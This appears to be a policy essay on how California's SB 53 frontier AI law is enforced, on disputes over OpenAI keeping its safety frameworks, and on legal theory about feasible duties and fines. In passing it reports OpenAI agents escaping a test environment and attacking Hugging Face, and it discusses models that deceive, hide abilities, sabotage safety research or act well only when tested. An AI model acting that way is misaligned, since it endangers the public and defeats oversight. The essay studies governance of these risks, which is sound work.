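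Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking SB 53. The law protects employees who report breaches, but it does not require any agency to check routinely whether developers follow their frameworks. As Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

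Earlier drafts did more to plan for violations. The committee's analysis lists what legislators gave up to meet opponents' concerns, including independent audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million, ten times the final figure. Legislators also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The final version kept most of what developers had to write but dropped much of what would have helped the state catch developers that didn't follow what they wrote.

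California still has to decide how to apply SB 53. The November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and others treats this as a problem of acting under uncertainty. If governments act too early, they may lock in policies that don't work, but if they wait, the public may go unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use. For that to work, California must settle which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports. The report also calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these decisions: one to the Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one, an adviser, to OpenAI.

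### Why self-written rules can reward vague promises

Letting a developer write its own safety rules is a strong form of asking for what it can do. The developer knows its models, staff and timetable better than any legislator, so it should be able to choose rules it can keep. If it breaks them, it has little basis for complaining that the state demanded the impossible. It can also revise them without waiting for a new law.

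However, a developer can avoid the penalty for broken promises by making vague ones. Suppose two developers each spend 12 business days testing a new model for loss of control. One promised 20 days in its framework, and the other promised "appropriate testing". They did the same work, but only the first broke its framework. Its lawyers will probably suggest promising "appropriate testing" in the next edition. The developer would then comply without testing any longer, and the public could no longer hold it to a specific number of days.

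In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, most companies already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including a pause in development, and often left it unclear who would decide. This doesn't prove that they were trying to avoid liability, because most of the frameworks came out before SB 53 took effect, and a company that doesn't know what its next model will be able to do has an honest reason to stay flexible. Stelling and colleagues also note that the legal definition of violating a framework remains unclear, so a cautious lawyer has little except the wording to rely on.

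Developers also face some pressure to make more specific commitments. Public grades can embarrass a company whose framework contains little, and customers or employees may prefer a developer that commits itself. The EU's rules can also lead to more specific frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It includes the measurable risk tiers that the Code calls for. If California can enforce everything in that document, its requirement that companies keep their commitments may make the European standard for those commitments binding.

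OpenAI qualified the promise, though, by writing that it would estimate risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Those words mattered in a later dispute about whether the company had followed its own framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the company's own rules required.

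OpenAI set out these rules in its Preparedness Framework, an older document that ranks dangerous capabilities. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI announced that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity and that it was activating the associated safeguards. It did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project argued that a "High" rating also triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case a model deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said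 GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in its tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

OpenAI also conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

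If a developer can explain an unclear promise on the day it releases a model, it can choose the explanation after learning what the model can do and what the safeguards would cost. Its reading may still be right, and OpenAI may have intended it all along. But outsiders cannot tell a sincere clarification from a convenient one, and SB 53 does not settle whose reading of an unclear promise counts.

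Even on OpenAI's reading, someone would have to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for this and relies on indirect ones. The Midas Project doubts the result because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also seems to have treated uncertainty differently in the two cases. It assumed without proof that the model was dangerous in cybersecurity, but when it lacked a definitive test for autonomy, it concluded from indirect evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary. The evidence against autonomy may have been stronger, but there would have been less to dispute if the framework had included a rule for inconclusive tests.

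A court might also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was binding. The Midas Project treated it as binding, but in February OpenAI had not yet published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it now names as its framework under SB 53.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

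### The missing risk tiers

The second dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework itself, which covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes tiers 1 to 3 for three of these risks. A model in the lowest tier for loss of control might deceive people only in narrow situations set up to provoke deception. A model in the highest tier would outperform the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitoring could not reliably rule out that it was evading human control.

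The Midas Project said in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards had sections on the four risks.

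OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating available.

Both sides can find support in the text. OpenAI promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and didn't explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. But it also wrote that it currently estimates how likely and how severe loss-of-control harm would be, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A reader could reasonably expect some sign of that review in the reports on three major releases.

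SB 53 itself also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it conducted under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI did assign tiers, the Attorney General could argue that they were results and belonged in the summary. If OpenAI did not, it would have to explain why the tiers were inappropriate or impracticable for those models. It might also argue that its tests under the Preparedness Framework were the assessment, and that the system cards summarised them adequately.

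The omission does little damage for cybersecurity, because the public can learn much of what a tier would have shown from the "critical" rating. It is more serious for loss of control, which has no category of its own in the Preparedness Framework. The framework does track whether a model can improve AI systems, but that is only one possible route to losing control.

In July, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put its misalignment safeguards in place, this time for models it used in-house. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company asked the state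 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. A company can sincerely want a stronger law while failing to follow the current one. It may also have commercial reasons to support rules that would burden its rivals.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project argues that developers tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The two disputes over OpenAI fit that description if the accusations are right. But a list of suspected failures can't show how often developers kept their commitments. Estimating that would require checking every release by every developer, including the ones that attracted no complaints.

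### California's investigation and lawsuit

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, his office served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. It has not announced any action against OpenAI over the missing risk tiers.

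The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the subpoena concerned incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. The office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026) that Bonta told an audience his team was looking very closely at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The broader monitoring could include compliance with SB 53, but the subpoena does not confirm the Midas Project's claims.

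The investigation led Bonta to sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The case is mainly about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

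The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. This may matter less than it seems, because the state can use its unfair competition law against business practices that other laws prohibit. Bonta could also win under the cited laws without showing that OpenAI broke its published framework.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued experiments despite signs that its safeguards were insufficient. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The company told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint, it answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a court accepts the obstruction allegation, regulators will have reason to doubt that a developer will cooperate once an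 investigation begins, even if it publishes a good deal beforehand. The court has not yet decided the case.

### What the record can support as a forecast

There is too little evidence to calculate a rate of violations. SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight companies and has been in force for less than a year. Even if eight developers were known to have obeyed it perfectly for a full year, that would not rule out a fairly high rate of violations. If each developer independently had a 31% chance of breaking the law in any year, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. With five developers, each could have a 45% chance of breaking the law and the chance of a perfect year would be the same.

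Developers' compliance is hard to judge because nobody knows how many breaches have gone unnoticed. Outsiders can easily spot a missing section in a system card, but they may never learn about a careless test or a disabled safeguard. They will therefore find more breaches of the first kind, even if the second kind is more common and more dangerous.

The number of accusations against a company is also a poor guide to how it compares with the others. OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study and has faced the most prominent accusations under SB 53. This may be partly because it publishes so much. The Midas Project could point to the missing tiers only because OpenAI had published tiers, and a developer with a vaguer framework would have given it less to compare.

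How companies treat promises they chose to make is weak evidence of how they would treat duties imposed on them. A developer will usually promise things that it already does or expects to find convenient. If it keeps those promises, a regulator can't assume that it would also accept a compulsory 20-day assessment or an outside veto. Gaps in the White House record also don't show that the same companies would ignore a binding law. The companies faced no penalty, and some had little idea what would count as fulfilment.

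Still, drafters can probably expect large developers to publish the documents a law requires, since many published frameworks before they had to, but those documents will often be less specific than a regulator would like. When California's legislators wrote SB 53, they similarly found that voluntary publication had become common but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

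A drafter should also expect arguments about wording when a company is about to release a model. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, but the causes are likely to affect other developers. A developer makes its promise before it knows what the model can do, tests may be inconclusive, and delay is expensive. These disputes can arise because the developer is unwilling to comply, because something can't be measured, or because the wording contains a mistake. The record so far does not show which of these explains OpenAI's conduct. A rule can prevent some disputes by stating what evidence a developer must produce and what it must do if the evidence is unclear.

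From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Both must combine the information and remove names, so the public will learn more about the industry but not which developer was responsible.

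## What should a rule demand when nobody yet knows how to comply?

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. If the law had required one, every developer without one, however careful, would have been in breach, and fines would not have produced the test. But a law that requires only existing tests leaves the public exposed to any dangers those tests miss.

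### Why laws usually avoid commanding the impossible

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is demanding the impossible. Rex makes it a crime to cough, sneeze or faint in his presence, and he requires citizens to appear within ten seconds of being summoned. Fuller saw law as the work of guiding conduct by rules, and a rule can't guide people who can't follow it.

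A good teacher may stretch pupils by asking for more than they can do, but Fuller argued that this does not justify laws that demand the impossible. When pupils fall short, the teacher can praise what they have achieved. An official must either punish people for failing to do the impossible, which is unjust, or ignore the breach, which weakens respect for the law. A regulator would face that choice if it demanded a test that none of six developers had.

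Fuller accepted that a builder who uses explosives may have to pay for any damage, however careful the builder was. The law makes the builder pay for the results of an activity that the builder can choose to avoid, but it doesn't order anyone to blast without risk. Training a frontier model is also optional, so if a rule tells developers to prove safety or stop, those who can't prove safety can still comply by stopping.

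### Four meanings of "infeasible"

A developer that calls a rule infeasible could mean any of four things:

- **Technically impossible.** No amount of time or money would help. A developer can't delete every copy of a model that the public has downloaded.
- **Not yet invented.** Someone may find a method, but nobody has it now. A reliable measure of loss-of-control risk is an example.
- **Ruinously costly.** The developer knows what to do but could not pay for it and stay in business.
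- **Impossible without falling behind rivals.** The developer could comply and survive, but competitors that did not comply would overtake it.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, included a rule that required a method nobody had. It called for tests with a safety margin, so that a model would stay below a danger threshold even after a sixfold scale-up. In a 2024 review reproduced on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the sixfold requirement. Better planning would not have produced the missing method, though it could have prevented another problem the review found, a round of tests that finished three days late.

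A drafter also has to ask for whom the rule is infeasible. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and said it would probably need help from the national security community. A government might be able to provide that help, which a company can't arrange alone.

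### The cotton dust decision

American courts have had to decide what "feasible" means in workplace law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers from toxic substances as far as is feasible. When OSHA limited cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs, manufacturers argued that the agency should have weighed the costs against the benefits.

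The Supreme Court disagreed in 1981, reading "feasible" as "capable of being done". A year earlier, the Court had overturned a limit on benzene because OSHA had not shown that the limit would reduce a significant risk. Together the decisions require OSHA to show that the danger is significant, but not that reducing it is worth the money.

In *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation*, Viscusi (1986) objected that feasibility can't be separated from cost, because almost any risk can be reduced with enough spending. Drivers would be safer if they all used large cars and stayed below 35 miles per hour, but few people think the gain is worth it. Many textile employers had already reduced dust to well below OSHA's limit, so a stricter limit was clearly feasible. In practice, OSHA had considered cost when it set different limits for different stages of processing. Viscusi thought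 that ignoring the balance between costs and benefits led to rules such as OSHA's arsenic standard, which cost almost $70 million for each life it was expected to save.

The courts did consider affordability. In a 1980 case about lead, a federal appeals court asked whether OSHA's limits would threaten the industry as a whole, and accepted that some firms might fail. That test is harder to apply to frontier AI, where the industry may consist of six companies.

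Viscusi's objection applies to AI testing too, since a developer could always test for another month. But weighing costs against benefits requires an estimate of how much that month would reduce the risk. Suppose it costs $100 million and lowers the chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people by one percentage point. It would save 100 lives on average, at $1 million each, which is cheap. If it lowers the chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it costs $1 billion per life saved. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer, so a regulator may have to ask what developers can do before it can judge which measures justify their cost.

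### Car emissions and technology-forcing rules

Legislators sometimes set a target beyond current technology, hoping companies will invent a way to reach it. Lawyers call this technology-forcing. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by the 1976 model year. No carmaker had a mass-produced car that could meet these targets. The fine was up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost.

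The Act allowed a one-year extension for companies that had tried in good faith. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, refused one in 1972. The carmakers sued, and in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) a federal appeals court told him to reconsider. The judges thought that wrongly refusing an extension could do great economic damage, while wrongly granting one would do little harm to the air.

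They also worried about Ford, the company furthest ahead. If the agency held firm until the last moment and then gave way because most carmakers were not ready, Ford might have paid for technology that its rivals did not need. A regulator that sets an ambitious target and then abandons it can put the developer that took the target most seriously at a disadvantage.

Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but imposed interim limits. More delays followed. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon deadline to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and it raised the nitrogen oxide limit to two and a half times the original. The original limit did not take effect until the mid-1990s.

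The cars still became much cleaner. Most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones, and by 1981 carmakers were widely using a type that dealt with all three pollutants. No carmaker had to meet the original deadlines, but most new cars met the original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in little more than a decade. Judging the law only by its missed deadlines would therefore make it look like a failure.

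The approach is harder to use for AI, partly because nobody can yet measure loss of control the way regulators could measure car emissions. A technician could run a car on a test stand and measure the grams of pollutant per mile, so the agency could tell how close each company was to complying and set interim limits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider could verify. A law might therefore have to force progress in measurement first, for instance by making developers share their evidence and fund research on tests.

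The two cases also differ in how much harm an extension can do. An extra year of dirtier new cars did limited damage, and later cars could be cleaner. If a regulator gives a developer an extra year to learn how to control a model, and lets the developer use it in the meantime, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

### What the best current evidence can establish

A rule could require a developer to prove that its model is not misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue goals the developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed attempts to make a related case. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It also lists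 weaknesses in this argument. For example, the models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, or recognise more often that they are being tested.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

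The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so reviewers with more access might have reached a firmer view. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

Another part of the report covers the risk that AI will automate research and development. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Developers and their reviewers may therefore disagree about whether a duty applies yet, as well as whether a developer has met it.

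A duty to prove that a model isn't misaligned would require something nobody can currently do. A duty to show that catastrophic risk is low may be achievable today, because a developer can point to what its models are unable to do. That argument will weaken as the models improve, so a developer could be able to comply with a law when it passes but not two models later.

The level of confidence a rule requires also matters. Suppose that one in ten models trained in a certain way is dangerously misaligned, and that the tests catch 80% of those and pass every safe model. A model that passes still has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. To reduce that to one in a thousand, the tests would have to catch about 99% of dangerous models. Developers don't know what share their tests catch, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. If a law required models to be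 "99.9% safe", developers would probably submit made-up numbers.

### Duties of result, effort and state of the art

French lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to make a proper effort. A railway must deliver its passengers unharmed, but a doctor has to treat patients with care, not cure them. An AI law can impose either duty, or require the best methods anyone knows.

| Duty | Example | Breach | Main weakness |
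|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Never lose control of a model | Any loss of control, however careful the developer was | A serious breach may come to light only after the harm |
| Effort | Spend 20 business days testing for loss of control | Skipping the work or cutting it short | Careful work may still miss the danger |
| State of the art | Use the best known tests | Using tests that are known to be worse | The best known tests may not be good enough |

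A duty of result requires an outcome but lets the developer choose its own methods, which is useful when the regulator knows less than the company. It works best when failures are visible and small enough to put right, so the drafter should look for a requirement that would be breached well before a catastrophe. One candidate is "no agent may leave its test environment". Escapes like those in California's complaint against OpenAI are much easier to count than a model's hidden goals, and a regulator could limit the number of escapes and lower the limit over time, as Congress did with exhaust gases. However, developers would have a reason to overlook escapes or define them narrowly.

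A duty of effort is the easiest to meet because it requires only work. It protects the public only if that work is useful, and a developer could comply by spending 20 days running tests that everyone knows are poor.

The EU's Code of Practice deals with this by asking for evaluations that are at least state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't defend a poor test by showing that its rivals use the same one. American courts reached a similar view in *T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judges held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

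A state-of-the-art duty also becomes more demanding as knowledge grows, without a new law, but somebody has to decide what the state of the art is. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in the UK, and such a body could decide that. Otherwise the decision will fall largely to the companies, which know most about current methods. They might be slow to publish a better test if publishing it would oblige them to use it on every model.

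Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a voluntary duty of this kind. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay a model until it has done so.

Even the best methods may be too weak for a very capable model. In that case, a developer could comply perfectly with a duty of effort or a state-of-the-art duty and the model would still be dangerous. The Code's limit on acceptable risk may not prevent this, because each developer sets its own limit.

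### Is stopping always achievable?

A stricter rule would require a developer to prove that a model is safe before training or releasing it. A developer that can't do so can still comply by not going ahead, just as Fuller's builder can avoid the burden by not starting. Many countries regulate medicines this way. A company that can't show its drug to be safe and effective may not sell it, but the law doesn't require the company to invent a better one.

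This answers the objection that the rule demands the impossible, if the duty applies early enough. That could mean before training, before heavy in-house use or before release, depending on when the danger begins.

If no evidence could satisfy the regulator, the rule would be a ban. A ban may be justified, but the legislature should defend it as one and count what the public would lose, such as medical research that the models might have sped up. It should also say what evidence would lift the ban. Developers would then have a strong reason to look for that evidence, because a new model could not go ahead without it, and delay would put pressure on them rather than on the regulator. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, the approaching deadline put pressure on the government, which had to give way or risk closing car factories.

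Developers also argue that stopping would achieve nothing if their rivals carried on. This objection concerns the consequences of stopping, not the ability to stop. Anthropic rewrote its policy because of this argument.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

The 2023 policy matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the capabilities of the company's models outpaced its ability to make them safe. According to the current policy's changelog, the 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company had adopted "prove it or do not proceed" for itself, although earlier versions also allowed it to loosen the safeguards if rivals went ahead without similar ones.

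Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to its industry recommendations.

It still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have helped double the pace of AI progress.

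1. Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

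These commitments leave out the case in which a careless rival is close behind. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and version 3.1 made clear that it remains free to pause. The policy therefore treats pausing as possible, but turns it from a duty into a choice except in the two situations above.

Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its commitment. The main one is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it made the change because of a forecast about its rivals.

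Another reason was that its thresholds proved ambiguous. In its February announcement, Anthropic said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company had added safeguards as a precaution, but thought this uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

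Anthropic also expected that some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible to put in place alone, and it found the political climate hostile to regulation. It considered defining those safeguards to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it chose commitments it called "difficult but still achievable".

Some of the old duties became public goals, and the company grades its progress toward them without promising to reach them. This is close to what Fuller's teacher does, because a company can report partial success without being in breach. The risk is that a goal may be easy. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

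### How strong is the reply from competition?

The change damaged confidence in voluntary promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other developer should make a promise that Anthropic could not. Nathan Calvin of Encode later criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow or stop. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that a company at the frontier has far more influence on its rivals' safety practices.

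That argument justifies continuing only if rivals would carry on during a pause, they would be less careful than Anthropic, and the influence Anthropic has by being at the frontier reduces risk by more than its own models add. Each of these may be true, but the company profits from believing all of them, and outsiders can't easily check the last.

Events later in 2026 suggest that competition leaves developers some room to slow down. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, though Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic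 was winning the race. Slowing some training is much easier than stopping until someone can prove that a model is safe, so these examples don't show that a company could withstand an indefinite pause.

Competition is a much weaker objection to a law than to a voluntary promise. A law can stop all the developers it covers at once, so a company that obeys need not fall behind the others. Anthropic says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and judge their safety arguments. The company's argument against pausing alone therefore also supports a binding rule.

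Developers in other countries remain a problem because the law doesn't reach them, and Anthropic recommends that governments harmonise their standards. Until they do, a legislature could adopt Anthropic's idea of using up a lead over competitors to allow for a delay. If the nearest developer outside the law's reach were eight months behind, a three-month delay would still leave the regulated companies ahead. A longer delay might be worthwhile if the model were dangerous enough.

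## Can a stricter rule produce less safety?

Even when every developer can follow a rule, a legislature has to decide how much to demand. A stricter rule can lead a company to do a lot for safety even if it falls a little short, but it can also lead the company to give up on complying. Economists have worked out when companies give up, mostly by studying pollution and workplace safety, and it depends largely on how the fines work.

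### Ten developers and a fixed fine

In 1979, the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser studied an agency that has a fixed budget and can't raise its fines. As Cohen (1998) explains in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, they found that if some firms might not comply, the agency should set a lower standard than it would if everyone obeyed. A stricter standard costs more to meet, so some firms stop meeting it, and the agency has no extra inspections or fines to bring them back into compliance. OSHA was close to this position in the 1980s. Viscusi calculated that it would inspect a given enterprise less than once in two centuries, and that its average penalty was $57 per violation.

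Suppose a law requires each of ten developers to do an amount of safety work, s. Meeting the standard costs a developer c × s², where c runs from 1 for the developer that finds safety work cheapest to 10 for the one that finds it most expensive. Each year the regulator inspects four developers at random and fines any violator it finds 100. The expected penalty for a violator is therefore 40, and a developer that thinks only about money will comply if compliance costs 40 or less.

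At s = 1, the developer with the highest compliance cost pays 10, so all ten comply. At s = 2, that developer pays exactly 40, and we can assume it still complies. At s = 3, the cost is nine times c, and only the four developers with the lowest costs comply. At s = 4, only two do. If we count safety as s for each developer that complies and zero for the rest, total safety is 10 at s = 1, 20 at s = 2, 12 at s = 3 and 8 at s = 4, so doubling the standard from 2 to 4 cuts total safety by more than half.

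Counting violators as zero exaggerates the loss, because companies have other reasons to be careful. Cohen reports an average compliance rate of 75% in the US pulp and paper industry between 1982 and 1985, although inspections were limited and fines were low. (Official rates may be too high. In a 1979 study that Cohen cites, only 200 of 921 pollution sources thought to be complying really were.)

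Suppose each developer would do one unit of safety work anyway to protect its reputation. Meeting s = 3 then costs it only 8c extra, so five developers comply and the other five still do one unit each. Total safety work is 20 units, the same as at s = 2, and falls to 16 at s = 4. Making the rule stricter still eventually reduces the total, but the decline starts at a higher standard and is smaller than it would be without the voluntary work.

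Violators can also do more harm than they did before the rule. Cohen cites the economist Hilary Sigman's estimate that banning the legal disposal of used oil significantly increases illegal dumping, which is more hazardous. An AI developer that found release rules too expensive might similarly keep its most capable model in-house, where outsiders would see less of it.

### Fines that grow with the shortfall

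In the example so far, a developer that does almost all the required work pays the same fine as one that does none. *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones, 1989) shows that the case for a lower standard depends on how the penalty changes with the size of the violation. After reviewing American inspection and penalty policies, Jones concluded that under the environmental laws then recent, agencies short of resources should set stricter standards.

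The reason is easier to see if the expected fine is 20 for each unit of missing work instead of a flat amount. Under a standard of s, a developer that does an amount a pays c × a² for the work and 20 × (s − a) in expected fines. The next bit of work costs it 2 × c × a per unit and saves it 20 per unit, so it stops at a = 10/c, or at the standard if that is lower. A developer with c = 5 will do two units whether the standard is 2, 3 or 4, while one with c = 1 will meet any standard up to 10.

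| Standard (s) | Total safety, flat expected fine of 40 | Total safety, 20 per missing unit | Total safety, 20 per missing unit, up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 22.3 | 8 |

With a fine of 20 per missing unit, a stricter standard never lowers total safety. Developers with high compliance costs carry on as before, while those with low costs do more. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, calls the idea behind this the principle of marginal deterrence. Once a company has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends only on how much the penalty grows with the violation. If the law requires 20 days of testing and the fine is flat, a developer that can't spare 20 days has no reason to do 12 rather than none.

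The flat fine still does better at s = 2, even though a developer that does nothing would pay 40 under either system. Partial work doesn't reduce a flat fine, so developers that would otherwise stop at one unit go on to two. A flat fine therefore suits a standard that the regulator is confident every developer will meet, and a graduated fine is safer if the regulator is unsure.

The last column is probably closest to most real laws, which let fines vary but cap them, as SB 53 does. In the example, a cap of 40 brings back much of the original problem. At s = 4, a developer with c = 3 would do 3.3 units under the uncapped fine, spending about 47 on work and fines. With the cap, it can do nothing and pay 40. Anyone drafting a graduated fine should check whether the cap is high enough for the fine to keep growing over the range of violations that matters.

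Even a flat fine can act as a graduated penalty. Cohen explains Jones's point that inspectors are likely to find very serious violations more easily, so the expected penalty rises with the severity of the violation. This might deter a developer from running no tests and having no records to show, but it would do less to deter one from running all the tests carelessly.

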